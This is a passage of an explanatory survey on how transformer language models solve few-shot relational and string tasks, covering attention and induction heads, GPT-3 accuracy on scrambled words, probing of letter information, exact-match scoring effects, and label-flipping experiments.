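# How language models solve simple relational and string tasks from a few examples

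## Few-shot prompts and the parts of a transformer

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes, for every entry in a fixed vocabulary, the probability that this entry comes next. Training on a very large body of text sets the model's weights, the numbers that govern this computation. After training, the model can do tasks it wasn't separately trained for, without any change to its weights, if the text it receives includes a few solved examples. For example, given "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Peru →", a model usually continues with "Lima".

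A text of this kind is called a few-shot prompt. It contains several solved input-output pairs, the examples, followed by one unsolved input, the query. The vocabulary comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which tested GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, under three conditions. The few-shot prompts held as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100. The one-shot prompts had a single example, and the zero-shot prompts had only an instruction in words. (Later work on word pairs often uses "zero-shot" for a query with no instruction either.) The weights never changed, so the model could gain from the examples only while processing the prompt. The paper calls this in-context learning, but notes that the term leaves open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or only recognises one that it met in training.

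### One prompt, token by token

Take a prompt with three examples and a query:

France → Paris
Japan → Tokyo
Egypt → Cairo
Peru →

The model does not receive letters. A separate program, the tokeniser, first cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or line breaks, and replaces each with its number in the vocabulary. If the tokeniser keeps every name, arrow and line break whole, the prompt has 14 tokens, at these positions:

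| Input | Arrow | Output | Line break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: France | 2: → | 3: Paris | 4 |
| 5: Japan | 6: → | 7: Tokyo | 8 |
| 9: Egypt | 10: → | 11: Cairo | 12 |
| 13: Peru | 14: → | | |

The model predicts the next token at every position, using only the tokens at that position and before it. At position 2, it can use one country and an arrow. At position 14, the last arrow, it can use all three examples and the query, and the most probable next token is its answer. Much of the research on these prompts therefore concentrates on that position. For instance, *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes methods that extract a representation of the task from it.

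Real tokenisers split many names into several tokens. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, kept only tasks whose outputs are single tokens. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, accepted longer answers but scored only the first token, so a capital split into several tokens counted as correct if the first one was right. Tokens also hide spelling. If "cats" is a single token, the model receives it as one number, which doesn't show that the word ends in *s*. Any skill with letters depends on what the model learned about that token in training.

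The arrow is only a convention. By default, Todd and colleagues put the letter Q before each input and A before each output, on separate lines, and then tried twenty other layouts. All the layouts share the structure [(x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N), x_q], where N pairs follow the same mapping and are followed by a query x_q whose output is missing.

### Families of task

Hendel and colleagues used 18 tasks in four groups, which they called algorithmic, translation, linguistic and knowledge. Todd and colleagues assembled more than 40, including other kinds of task such as judging the sentiment of a film review, sorting news by topic, answering multiple-choice questions and picking a person's name out of a sentence. The table below leaves out these other kinds. It divides the simple word and string tasks a little more finely and adds the case where the symbols have no prior connection.

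| Family | Typical tasks | Example pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Factual relations | Country to capital, person to language, product to company | France → Paris; Macron → French |
| Word relations | Antonyms, synonyms | happy → sad; spirited → fiery |
| Inflection | Plural, past tense, gerund | cat → cats; go → going |
| Translation | French or Spanish to English | bonjour → hello; hola → hello |
| String operations | Capitalise, next letter, first or last item of a list | a → A; a,b,c → c |
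| Rules over arbitrary symbols | Swap or repeat symbols that have no learned relation | K 7 → 7 K |

The first four families are relational tasks, though they are not sharply separate from string tasks. Capitalising changes a word's spelling, but if "brown" and "Brown" are separate vocabulary entries, the model needs a link from one to the other, much as it needs a link from Poland to Warsaw. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) accordingly studies uppercasing, past tenses and capital cities together as one-to-one relations. Choosing the last item of a list is different because the answer is already in the prompt.

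Many relations allow more than one correct output for the same input. "Simple" has both "difficult" and "complex" as antonyms, and "answer" has two good Spanish translations. Todd and colleagues kept one output for each such input, choosing it with the help of GPT-4 and checking the antonyms by hand. A model that gives the other acceptable word is marked wrong, so scores on antonyms and translation are harder to interpret than scores on capitals.

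### The forward pass

Most of the models in this literature are decoder-only transformers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this design as standard for the GPT, Gemini and Claude families, but notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the architectures of GPT-4 and GPT-5. A transformer is a stack of layers. One run through the whole stack is called a forward pass, and it produces one next token.

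The pass begins with a lookup. Each token number selects a vector, its embedding: a list of 768 numbers in the smallest model that Brown and colleagues trained, and of 12,288 in the largest. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. Every layer then adds something to it. Write h(l) for the stream at a given position after layer l, a(l, j) for the output of attention head j in that layer, and m(l) for the output of the layer's MLP, a small neural network that the next paragraphs explain. Todd and colleagues give the rule as

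h(l) = h(l−1) + [a(l, 1) + a(l, 2) + … + a(l, J)] + m(l)

where J is the number of heads in the layer. Applied from the first layer to the last, the rule makes the final vector a plain sum of the embedding and everything that the heads and MLPs have added. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights and a favourite of this research, has 28 layers of 16 heads, so its sum contains 448 head outputs and 28 MLP outputs besides the embedding. One last matrix, the unembedding, converts the vector at the final position into a score for each vocabulary entry. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and scaling the results to sum to one.

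This additive form lets a researcher remove or replace one term and observe what happens to the answer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) made it central to the study of transformers. Later terms still depend on earlier ones. A head in layer 10 reads the sum built up by layers 1 to 9, so a change in layer 3 also changes what layer 10 adds. Only heads in the same layer have no access to each other's output.

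Attention heads are the only parts of a transformer that move information from one position to another. Each head has matrices that convert the residual stream at every position into three much shorter vectors, often of 64 or 128 numbers: a query (unrelated to the query in the prompt), a key and a value. To compute its output at position 14, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key at each of positions 1 to 14. The dot product is large when two vectors point the same way. Softmax turns these scores into attention weights, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 would become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head averages the value vectors using these weights, and another matrix converts the average to the full width of the residual stream so it can be added back. The queries and keys determine where the head takes information from, and the value and output matrices determine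 what information it moves. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two functions are separable, so a head can copy accurately from the wrong position, or attend to the right position and carry over little useful information.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron), also called a feed-forward layer, works on each position separately, so it cannot fetch information from other tokens. It multiplies the stream vector by one matrix, which typically produces four times as many numbers as the stream has, applies a nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original width. Its output can, for example, shift the vector at the last position from favouring the token "Poland" to favouring "Warsaw". *Failure by Interference* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which a layer's heads first add their outputs to the stream and the MLP then works on the result.

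### Induction heads and the limits of copying

Elhage and colleagues found that two heads in different layers can combine into a simple and general copying procedure, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents it as the prototypical circuit. Suppose the text so far is A B C A. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it, so the stream at position 2 carries both its own token, B, and a trace of the preceding token, A. In the later layer, a second head, called the induction head, forms a query vector at position 4 from the current token, A. This query matches the key at position 2, which contains the trace of A. The induction head then attends to position 2, carries over the value for B, and raises the score of B as the next token. It needs the previous-token head because, without the trace, the query would match the earlier A at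 position 1 instead of the token after it. Transformers with a single attention layer therefore do not develop induction heads.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, turned this into a test that works on models too large to reverse-engineer. They show a model a sequence of random tokens and then repeat it. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and raises that token's score (copying). The tokens are random so that the model can't use statistics from its training text to predict them. The definition covers behaviour on literal repeats, but they also proposed that the same heads complete patterns whose elements are merely similar. Researchers dispute how much these heads contribute to few-shot answers.

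Literal copying cannot complete the Peru prompt, because "Lima" does not appear in it. The link between Peru and Lima has to come from the weights. The current token, at position 14, is an arrow. The earlier arrows, at positions 2, 6 and 10, are followed by Paris, Tokyo and Cairo, so an induction head would raise the scores of three wrong answers. Matching on "Peru" would not help either, since the word occurs only once, in the query. Copying may still help indirectly, because raising the scores of three capitals could push the output towards names of capitals, but it would not make Lima more likely than Quito.

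A task is extractive if its answer appears in the prompt and abstractive if it doesn't. To compare the two, Merullo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Medium, a model with 24 layers, one solved question about Somalia and then asked for the capital of Poland. They applied the unembedding to the residual stream at different depths to see which token ranked first. "Poland" ranked first in layers 15 to 18, and "Warsaw" from layer 19 on. When the prompt stated before the question that the capital of Poland is Warsaw, "Warsaw" ranked first from layer 16, and the stage where "Poland" ranked first disappeared.

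They then removed MLP layers, starting from the top of the stack. The prompts asked about the colours of objects and included one solved example, whose answer differed by a single character between two versions. If the example's answer was "silver", the model could copy "brown" from the query; if it was "Silver", the model had to produce "Brown", which was not in the prompt. Removing 24 MLP layers from BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, reduced accuracy by 17% on the copying version and by 73%, to 1%, on the other. Because the layers were removed together, the result doesn't identify which of them mattered, but it shows that in these models answers from outside the prompt depend on the late MLP layers far more than copied answers do.

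### Identifying the task and carrying it out

To answer the Peru prompt correctly, the model has to infer from the examples that the prompt is about capitals, and it has to find the capital of Peru. A wrong answer can indicate which part failed. "Quito", the capital of Ecuador, suggests that the model identified the task but failed to carry it out, whereas "Spanish" would fit a different relation, such as country to language.

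Three examples rarely determine the rule completely. Paris, Tokyo and Cairo are all capitals, and each is also the largest city in its country. Lima is both as well, so a model that answers "Lima" for Peru may have used either rule, or a loose preference for famous cities. Telling the two rules apart requires a query such as Brazil, whose capital is Brasília and whose largest city is São Paulo.

Hendel and colleagues put the distinction into a formula. With S for the examples, x for the query and T for the whole transformer, they propose

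T([S, x]) = f(x; A(S))

Here A is a procedure that condenses the examples into a single vector without using the query, and f applies the rule in that vector to the query without using the examples again. A transformer need not work this way. Attention gives the last position access to the examples and the query in every layer, so a model could mix the two throughout, or it could compare the query with each example input and reuse the output of the closest one. Reusing an output can work for sorting reviews into positive and negative, but it fails for capitals, because the country in the prompt most similar to Peru has a different capital. The task requires the model to infer the rule and apply it, but whether it does so in separate places has to be tested by experiment.

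Another similar-sounding pair of terms draws a different distinction. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025), "task recognition" means favouring the set of permitted labels, such as "positive" and "negative", over all other words, and "task learning" means choosing the right label within that set. In layer-by-layer measurements, the right label scored higher than the wrong one after only a few layers, while the labels as a group overtook other words much later. So one cannot safely assume that a model recognises the task before it chooses the answer.

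The importance of each of the two jobs also depends on the family of tasks. For capitals, the examples only need to indicate a relation that the weights already hold, since examples about other countries can't reveal the capital of Peru. For a rule over arbitrary symbols, the examples may have to supply the rule itself.

### Kinds of evidence

Researchers measure how often a model answers correctly, by task, model size and number of examples. They also alter the examples in a prompt, for instance by reassigning the outputs at random, and measure how the answers change. In interventions, they replace or disable internal activations during a forward pass. One result of this work is the function vector, a sum of average head outputs that can make a model perform a task without examples. In training experiments, researchers train models, usually small ones, on data they control to find out under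 what conditions the ability appears. In theoretical work, they specify a procedure that would solve such prompts and work out whether a transformer could implement it or would learn it in training.

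## Accuracy by task and model size

In 2020, Brown and colleagues measured how often eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion weights, answered few-shot prompts correctly. These models are long out of date, but they are useful for comparing sizes because one team trained all eight in much the same way.

### Scrambled words and analogies in GPT-3

To test whether a model could learn an unfamiliar operation from a prompt, the team invented five tasks that require restoring a distorted word. In the cycled-letters task, "lyinevitab" should become "inevitably". The harder anagram task shuffles all but the first and last letters ("criroptuon" for "corruption"), while the easier one also keeps the second and second-to-last letters in place ("opoepnnt" for "opponent"). In symbol insertion, a random punctuation mark or space separates the letters, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" for "succession".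 In the reversal task, the word is spelled backwards, so "stcejbo" should become "objects". The tasks used 10,000 of the most frequent English words, each 5 to 14 letters long, and the few-shot prompts held 100 examples.

The test of relations between words used 374 analogy questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Each question gives a pair of words, such as "audacious" and "boldness", and the model must choose which of five other pairs has the same relation. These prompts included 20 examples, and guessing would score 20%. The few-shot scores below are percentages, with the analogy scores rounded to whole numbers.

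| Task | 125M | 350M | 760M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol insertion | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 4.2 | 6.6 | 11.0 | 27.3 | 67.2 |
| Easier anagram | 1.9 | 4.8 | 7.6 | 9.9 | 12.6 | 18.9 | 25.6 | 39.7 |
| Cycled letters | 4.6 | 9.3 | 10.7 | 14.5 | 16.7 | 21.9 | 27.7 | 37.9 |
| Harder anagram | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 8.4 | 15.1 |
| Reversed words | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
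| SAT analogies | 31 | 40 | 43 | 41 | 48 | 52 | 54 | 65 |

Accuracy on cycled letters and both kinds of anagram improved with every increase in model size. Accuracy on symbol insertion appears to rise more abruptly, since only the largest model solved most of the items. But that model has 13 times as many weights as the next largest, while no other step in size is more than threefold. The symbol insertion score had also more than doubled between 6.7 and 13 billion weights. A model of 50 billion weights might well have scored between the two largest models.

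The largest model did much worse on scrambled words when it had fewer examples. With a single example, its score fell from 67.2% to 45.4% on symbol insertion and from 37.9% to 21.7% on cycled letters. With only an instruction, it fell to 8.3% and 3.7%. Brown and colleagues concluded that the model seems to learn these operations from the prompt, although they could not rule out that similar puzzles occurred in the training text. The examples might also have helped by clarifying the instruction. Separating these explanations requires prompts with wrong or relabelled examples.

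On the analogies, only the largest model clearly benefited from examples. It scored 53.7% with no examples and 65.2% with 20, while college applicants averaged 57%. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 52.7% and 53.5%, and several of the smaller models did slightly worse with examples than without them. With 374 questions, the sampling error of each score is about 2.5 points, so these smaller differences mean little. Scores without examples rose from 35.6% to 53.7% across the series, so knowledge of the relations grew over the whole range of sizes.

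GPT-3 solved 15% of the harder anagrams but fewer than 1% of the reversed words, which is the strangest result in the table. A person with a pencil would probably find reversal easier, because a simple rule gives the only solution, whereas solving an anagram means searching for a real word that fits, and there may be several.

### The order in which models acquire tasks

Comparing finished models of different sizes shows how size affects what models can do, but not which skills a given model learns first. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, followed individual open models through training, using checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at intervals) released by the developers. The models included OLMo-2 with 1, 7 and 13 billion weights, OLMo-3 with 7 billion, Amber and Crystal with 7 billion each, and Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion.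 The researchers tested about 20 checkpoints of each model, up to the first trillion tokens of training.

The suite contained 53 simple tasks and 38 composed ones, all scored by exact match, which gives credit only if the whole answer is right. The simple tasks included copying a string such as "gTpigTHK", changing a letter's case, forming plurals and gerunds, translating words, naming capitals and currencies, completing letter-string analogies, and answering arithmetic, logic and reading questions. Each composed task chained simple operations. For example, the model had to turn "run" into "RUNNING", or translate "hola" to "hello" and reverse it to get "olleh". These tasks resemble two-hop questions, except that the second step is usually a string operation.

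Researchers recorded the first checkpoint at which each model passed a fixed accuracy on each task, usually 80%. Models learned copying and resolving simple pronouns first, followed by changing case, then forming plurals and gerunds, then tasks that need knowledge, such as translation. Harder tasks and tasks composed of simpler ones came last. The researchers compared pairs of models using a rank correlation, which is 1 if both models learn the tasks in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Over 45 pairs, the correlation averaged 0.81, with a minimum of 0.64.

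This agreement depends on the fixed threshold. When Liu and colleagues instead counted a task as acquired at the checkpoint where a model reached half of its own best score, the average correlation fell to 0.53, and for one pair it was only 0.09. They attribute this to weak models, which can reach half of a poor best score very early without having learned anything useful. The 0.81 may also be slightly inflated, because tasks that a model never acquired tied for last place in its ranking. Some of the agreement may therefore come from many models failing to acquire the same tasks, rather than from a shared order among the tasks they did learn.

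As the authors had predicted, composed tasks usually came after their parts, in 54 of the 76 cases counted. In 19 others the composed task came before one of its parts, and in 3 it came before both. All three involved picking the first letter. This may be because the example of the simple task takes the first letter of a whole sentence, while the composed tasks take it from a single word. A model can also find the first letter of a translation without translating if the two words begin with the same letter, as "hello" and "hola" do.

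One would expect much of this order even if learning the parts taught the model nothing about combining them. Suppose a model translates 85% of words correctly and uppercases 85% correctly. If the errors are independent, it will do both correctly for about 72% of words, so it passes the 80% threshold on each part but not on the combination. The 54 cases are therefore consistent with skills building on one another, but they don't show that this happens.

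Reversal was again the exception. Twelve of the 38 composed tasks end with a reversal, and accuracy on these was usually 0 throughout training. If a task that is never learned counts as learned last, these tasks fit the predicted order but don't really test it.

Liu and colleagues also linked the order of learning to the models' internal activations. For each task, they averaged an activation vector (in most models, the residual stream at the last position) over prompts that the model answered correctly. They then left out one composed task at a time and predicted its accuracy curve from the curves of tasks with similar vectors. The predictions accounted for roughly 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. When they used only simple tasks as the basis, the typical error grew by 13.5 percentage points, so the composed tasks' curves shared something that their parts lacked. They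 excluded the reversals from this test because accuracy on them stayed at zero, which left no change to predict.

### Letters inside tokens

The model probably has trouble with letters because it works on tokens. Suppose the tokeniser cuts "inevitably" into "inev", "it" and "ably". Cycling the last two letters to the front gives "lyinevitab", which the tokeniser might cut into "ly", "ine", "vit" and "ab". A person can see that two letters have moved, but the model receives two sequences with no token in common.

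How much tokenization matters depends on the task. Giving the first letter of "inevitably" requires only the first letter of one token, "inev". Counting the letters requires the lengths of all three tokens, which are 4, 2 and 4. Reversing the word requires every letter in every token. The model must put those letters in the opposite order and then produce tokens that spell "ylbativeni", a string that was probably not in its training data. Brown and colleagues made the same point about their scrambled words, since GPT-3's tokens average about 0.7 of a word each.

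Models learn a good deal of spelling from their training text. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025), models saw three examples and then had to spell a single token letter by letter. LLaMA3-8B, which has 8 billion weights, spelled 94% of tokens perfectly, and Amber spelled 59%. The two models were tested on different sets of tokens because each has its own vocabulary. Every model got the first letter right more than 94% of the time. Accuracy fell for later letters but stayed above 70% up to the fifth.

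Results on CUTE, a benchmark of spelling and letter manipulation, give more direct evidence that tokenisation affects accuracy. *Byte Language Models* (2026) reports ten scores for each task. For spelling, five are between 52% and 82% on ordinary words but at least 99% on random strings, while the other five are at least 99% on both. One would expect this split between models that read tokens and models that read single bytes, which for English text are single characters. A tokeniser usually has to break a random string into very short pieces, so a token model gets nearly the same letter-by-letter input as a byte model. The gap is wider for inserting a letter into a word, where one group scores 17% to 32% and the other over 99%.

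Access to a word's letters is not always enough for a model to reverse it, though. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) describes a model with 816 million weights whose token embeddings include spelling information. This helped the model pick out the letter at a given position, but it scored 0% on 100 reversal problems, the same as a model without the spelling information. Both tended to write the word forwards, giving "wheat" where the answer was "taehw". So the model also has to learn the procedure for reversing.

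*CharBench* (2025), another benchmark of character tasks, offers evidence that the tokeniser is not the only cause of errors. When models count how often a letter occurs in a word, their accuracy depends strongly on the true count and less on how the tokeniser splits the word. This is compatible with the CUTE results, because CharBench compares different words within models that all read tokens. A difficulty that tokenisation causes for every word would hardly show up in such a comparison.

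### Letter information in 16 models

A model that gives the wrong last letter may lack the information or fail to use it. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, examined this in 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. They set nine tasks on English words of three to nine letters. Five ask for the first letter, the last letter, the letter at a given position, the most frequent letter, or the letter just before a named one. The other four ask whether a word contains a certain letter, how often a letter occurs, how long the word is, or how many different letters it has.

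Each prompt contained either no examples or three. Without examples, the larger models often continued the sentence instead of answering, so Acharya and colleagues judged the models' answers only on the three-example prompts. They compared these answers with those of a probe, a classifier trained to read the correct answer from the model's activations and tested on words that were not in its training data.

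For the last letter, the models' answers improved steeply with size. In the three smallest models, with 0.6 to 1 billion weights, the answers were right 42 percentage points less often than the probe. In the three largest, with 9 to 14 billion, the probe was right 99% to 100% of the time and the answers were only about 1 point behind. The gap also narrowed for word length, from 24 points to 4. For the letter at a given position, the models did about as well as the probe at every size, and for the letter before a named one, the gap grew from 8 to 14 points. Even the narrowing for the last letter may only reflect the fact that the probe cannot score above 100%, and the claim was withdrawn when a scale that corrects for this ceiling no longer showed the narrowing clearly.

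The main experiment separated what the model represents about the word from what appears once the prompt contains a question. One prompt used the word in a neutral sentence, such as *The word "cat" appears in this sentence.* It contained no question, so the activations at "cat" could not depend on one. Another prompt included a question about the property, and the probe read the last position, where the model gives its answer.

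A high probe score can come from a shortcut. For example, a simple predictor given only a word's length and the set of letters in it, without their order, named the last letter correctly for about 55% of words. Acharya and colleagues therefore counted only the part of a probe's score that exceeded the best such predictor's. Their original counting task failed this check in 14 of the 16 models, largely because a word needs to be long to contain the same letter three times. After they rebuilt the task to remove this and similar clues, 14 of the 16 models passed.

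In the neutral sentence, the probe could read the first, last and most frequent letters from the word's own tokens in all 16 models. For the last letter, it scored an average of 31 points above the simple predictor. About three quarters of that advantage was present in the token embeddings, before the first layer. The advantage did not grow reliably with model size, so a model with 0.6 billion parameters holds information about last letters in much the same way as one with 14 billion.

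The question added a second source of information at the answer position, which did grow with model size. In prompts without examples, each tenfold increase in the number of weights raised the difference between the question prompt and the neutral sentence by about 13 points for the last letter, 19 for the most frequent letter, 14 for the letter at a given position and 9 for the letter before a named one. The growth came from the second half of the layers, and size made no measurable difference in the first quarter. In the smallest model, the answer position held less readable information about the last letter than the word itself did, but in Phi-4, the largest, it held more.

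The probe could hardly read word length from the word's tokens, but with three examples it beat the simple predictor by 38 points at the answer position. The model seems to compute the length only when the prompt requires it. For the last letter, about 70% of the question's effect depended on asking specifically for the last letter, since a question about another feature of the word's spelling added little.

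Acharya and colleagues warn that the 16 checkpoints are not independent draws, because they come from seven related families. The larger models may also differ from the smaller ones in training data and design as well as in size. The trends hold within families too, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it. The probes have a more basic limit: they show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. Part of what the probes detect at the word may be the identity of its last token. A probe that has learned that words ending in the token "ing" end in *g* can apply this to a new word without any general knowledge of spelling.

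### How exact-match scoring produces jumps

Exact-match scoring can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose an answer has five letters and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Exact match requires all five, so the answer counts as correct with probability p⁵. When p rises by half, from 0.6 to 0.9, the score rises more than sevenfold, from about 8% to 59%.

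| Accuracy per letter | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, five letters | 3% | 8% | 17% | 33% | 59% | 77% |

If per-letter accuracy rose by ten percentage points with each larger model in a series, exact-match scores would stay low at first and then climb steeply. A reader could easily conclude that the ability had appeared at a particular size. The effect is stronger for longer words. With ten letters, the exact-match score would be 0.6% at a per-letter accuracy of 60%, and 35% at 90%.

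The formula is only approximate because real errors are not independent. A model that loses its place in a word tends to get all the remaining letters wrong, and if errors cluster this way, more answers are entirely right than p⁵ predicts. The formula also applies only when the model builds its answer in several steps. In GPT-3's scrambled-word tasks, the answer was a common English word, which is often a single token and so is right or wrong as a whole. Exact-match scoring of the output therefore can't by itself explain the steep rise in accuracy on symbol insertion, although the model may have needed to read several letters of the input correctly to find the word.

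The same effect influences the order in which models appear to learn tasks during training, when a task counts as learned once its accuracy passes a threshold. To reach 80% exact-match accuracy, a model needs to get the token right 80% of the time if the answer is one token long, but about 96% of the time for each token if the answer has five. Tasks with longer answers will therefore tend to reach the threshold later. But length can't account for the whole order that Liu and colleagues found, because copying a string of eight random letters was among the first tasks the models learned.

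Giving credit for each letter produces smoother curves, but it can reward the wrong procedure. The model that wrote "wheat" instead of "taehw" would score 20% for copying the word, because reversal leaves the middle of its five letters in place. Both measures are needed to distinguish a model that is partway to reversing words from one that isn't reversing them at all.

Simpler scoring mistakes can matter even more. At one stage, Acharya and colleagues read the answers of Gemma-2-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, at the wrong token position and measured its accuracy on first letters as 9.8%. When they let the model write its answers freely, it scored 100%.

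### Saturated and unsaturated tasks

Open models of moderate size get nearly perfect scores on the easiest letter tasks. Gemma-2-9B identifies first letters without error, the three largest models that Acharya and colleagues tested identify the last letter correctly about 98% of the time, and LLaMA3-8B spells most single tokens perfectly. These tasks can no longer distinguish good models from better ones, but they are still useful for comparing small models or tracking a model through training.

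Models are less accurate on tasks that change the order or number of letters. In the lower-scoring group of CUTE results, the best score for letter insertion was 32%. Accuracy on reversal was at or near zero for GPT-3 in 2020 and for the 816-million-weight model of 2026. It was also usually at or near zero in the composed tasks that Liu and colleagues ran on models of up to 13 billion weights.

None of these is a frontier model of 2026, so their failures don't show how well the largest current systems reverse words. The prompts also asked for an immediate answer. If a model first writes a word out letter by letter, each letter is a separate token, and the model can reverse the word by copying those tokens in the opposite order.

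## Altered examples and what they show about learning from the prompt

GPT-3 could restore scrambled words by learning the task from the examples in the prompt or only by recognising a familiar operation. Both would lead to the same answer when the examples are correct, so researchers change the outputs in the examples. A model that learns the mapping from input to output should then answer differently from one that only recognises a task it already knows.

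### One prompt with four sets of labels

Suppose the task is to judge whether a phrase from a film review is positive or negative. This is a classification task, which means the answer comes from a small fixed set. Researchers usually call these answers labels. The table shows the same prompt with correct labels and in three altered versions. The last two rows give the expected answer for the query "a charming comedy".

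| Input | Correct | Random | Flipped | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a gorgeous film | positive | positive | negative | foo |
| a dull script | negative | positive | positive | bar |
| wonderful acting | positive | negative | negative | foo |
| a tedious mess | negative | negative | positive | bar |
| Answer if the model only recognises the task | positive | positive | positive | foo or bar, by chance |
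| Answer if the model only learns the mapping | positive | either, by chance | negative | foo |

In the random version, a coin toss decides each label. Here two of the four are wrong, so the pairs support no consistent rule. The flipped version follows a consistent rule, but it contradicts the meaning of the words. In the unrelated version, the labels have no meaning that could help. A real model may both recognise the task and learn from the examples, and its answer depends on which influence is stronger.

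### Random labels

The best-known experiment with random labels comes from Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They tested six models, from GPT-2 Large with 774 million weights to GPT-3 with 175 billion, on 16 classification and 10 multiple-choice datasets, but used only six of these datasets for the two largest models. Each prompt normally held 16 examples. They scored every model with both a direct method, which picks the most probable label given the text, and a channel method, which picks the label that makes the text most probable.

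Random labels usually lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Other changes lowered scores more. With direct scoring, replacing the real labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points more than using random labels from the correct set. Inputs from an unrelated source lowered scores by 3 to 16 points for most of the models. When Min and colleagues showed only inputs or only labels, scores fell close to those without any examples, or below them. They concluded that the examples help mainly by showing what the inputs, the possible answers and the format look like. They wrote that if learning means picking up the mapping in the examples, these models do not learn new tasks from the prompt.

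The averages make this conclusion look firmer than it is. In a task with two labels, about half of the random labels are still correct. When every label was wrong, GPT-J lost nearly 10 points in classification, though it still did better than without examples. With random labels, it lost nearly 14 points on one dataset of financial news. With direct scoring, GPT-2 Large, GPT-J and a third model with 6.7 billion weights also had little accuracy to lose, because they were not significantly better than guessing on many classification datasets.

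### Flipped and unrelated labels

A year later, *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Jerry Wei and colleagues, 2023) tested flipped and unrelated labels on five model families: GPT-3, InstructGPT, Codex, PaLM and Flan-PaLM. The seven classification tasks included judging sentiment, detecting hate speech and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The prompts had 16 examples per label, and each model answered 100 queries per task.

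The team scored answers to flipped prompts against the true labels, so a model that follows the examples should score below 50%. Over the six tasks with two labels, text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Reversing all its original answers would have given 9.7%. PaLM fell as low as 31%. The original GPT-3 models, including the one with 175 billion weights, dropped only to about 50%.

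When the labels were "foo" and "bar", small models lost much of their accuracy, while large models lost little. At deciding whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM was near chance with 8 and 62 billion weights but well above it with 540 billion. On the same task and at detecting hate speech, two earlier Codex models were near chance, while code-davinci-002 scored over 80%.

Flan-PaLM is PaLM after further training on tasks with written instructions. This training made unrelated labels easier to learn, and the 8-billion-weight model gained 9.6 points. But no Flan-PaLM model fell below chance on flipped labels. In a summary of the study, Wei and Zhou (2023) concluded that instruction training strengthens the use of prior knowledge more than the ability to learn a mapping.

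Wei and colleagues also concluded that the ability to override prior knowledge emerges with size. Their reasoning is partly circular, because they counted all the GPT-3 models as small on the grounds that those models behaved alike. OpenAI has not published the sizes of the InstructGPT and Codex models. PaLM gives the cleanest comparison, since its three sizes share training data and procedure, but three sizes are too few to show where a threshold lies.

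### Learning a mapping and overriding a meaning

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, tried to measure recognition and learning separately. A model that only recognises the task, on their definition, uses the example inputs and the labels but ignores which label belongs to which input:

P(y | x_q, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = P(y | x_q, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ})

Here x_q is the query and y is a possible answer. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* uses "recognition" more narrowly, to mean only favouring the permitted labels. Pan and colleagues measured recognition using random labels. To measure learning, they removed all instructions, used numbers such as 0 and 1 as labels, and chose again for each prompt which number stood for which class.

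They ran both tests on 16 classification datasets with GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models, from 350 million to 175 billion weights. Accuracy with random labels hardly changed with model size or the number of examples, and even the smallest GPT-3 model was about 10 points above chance with eight examples. Accuracy with numbers as labels rose with both model size and the number of examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did about as well with numbers as with ordinary, correct labels. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, later found that the two abilities compete during training, and that few-shot performance is worse when the competition is stronger.

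The largest GPT-3 model therefore learned a mapping to arbitrary numbers, yet in the experiments of Wei and colleagues it followed flipped labels no more often than chance. The two teams used different tasks and prompts, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests a problem with using flipped labels to test learning. Flipped labels make the examples conflict with what the model already knows about words like "positive", and the score measures which has more influence on the answer. A model may learn the flipped mapping quite well and still give the ordinary answer because the label's usual meaning has a stronger effect.

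Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, measured how strong the two influences are in three models with 3 to 4 billion weights. Their prompts had 12 examples of a simple distinction, such as animals against food. They ran each prompt once with the natural labels ("animal" and "food") and once with the two words exchanged. In both cases, they took the log-probability of the answer that fits the examples and subtracted that of the other label. Call this difference the margin, the part of it that follows the examples R, and the part that follows the meaning of the words P. Then

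margin with natural labels = R + P
margin with exchanged labels = R − P

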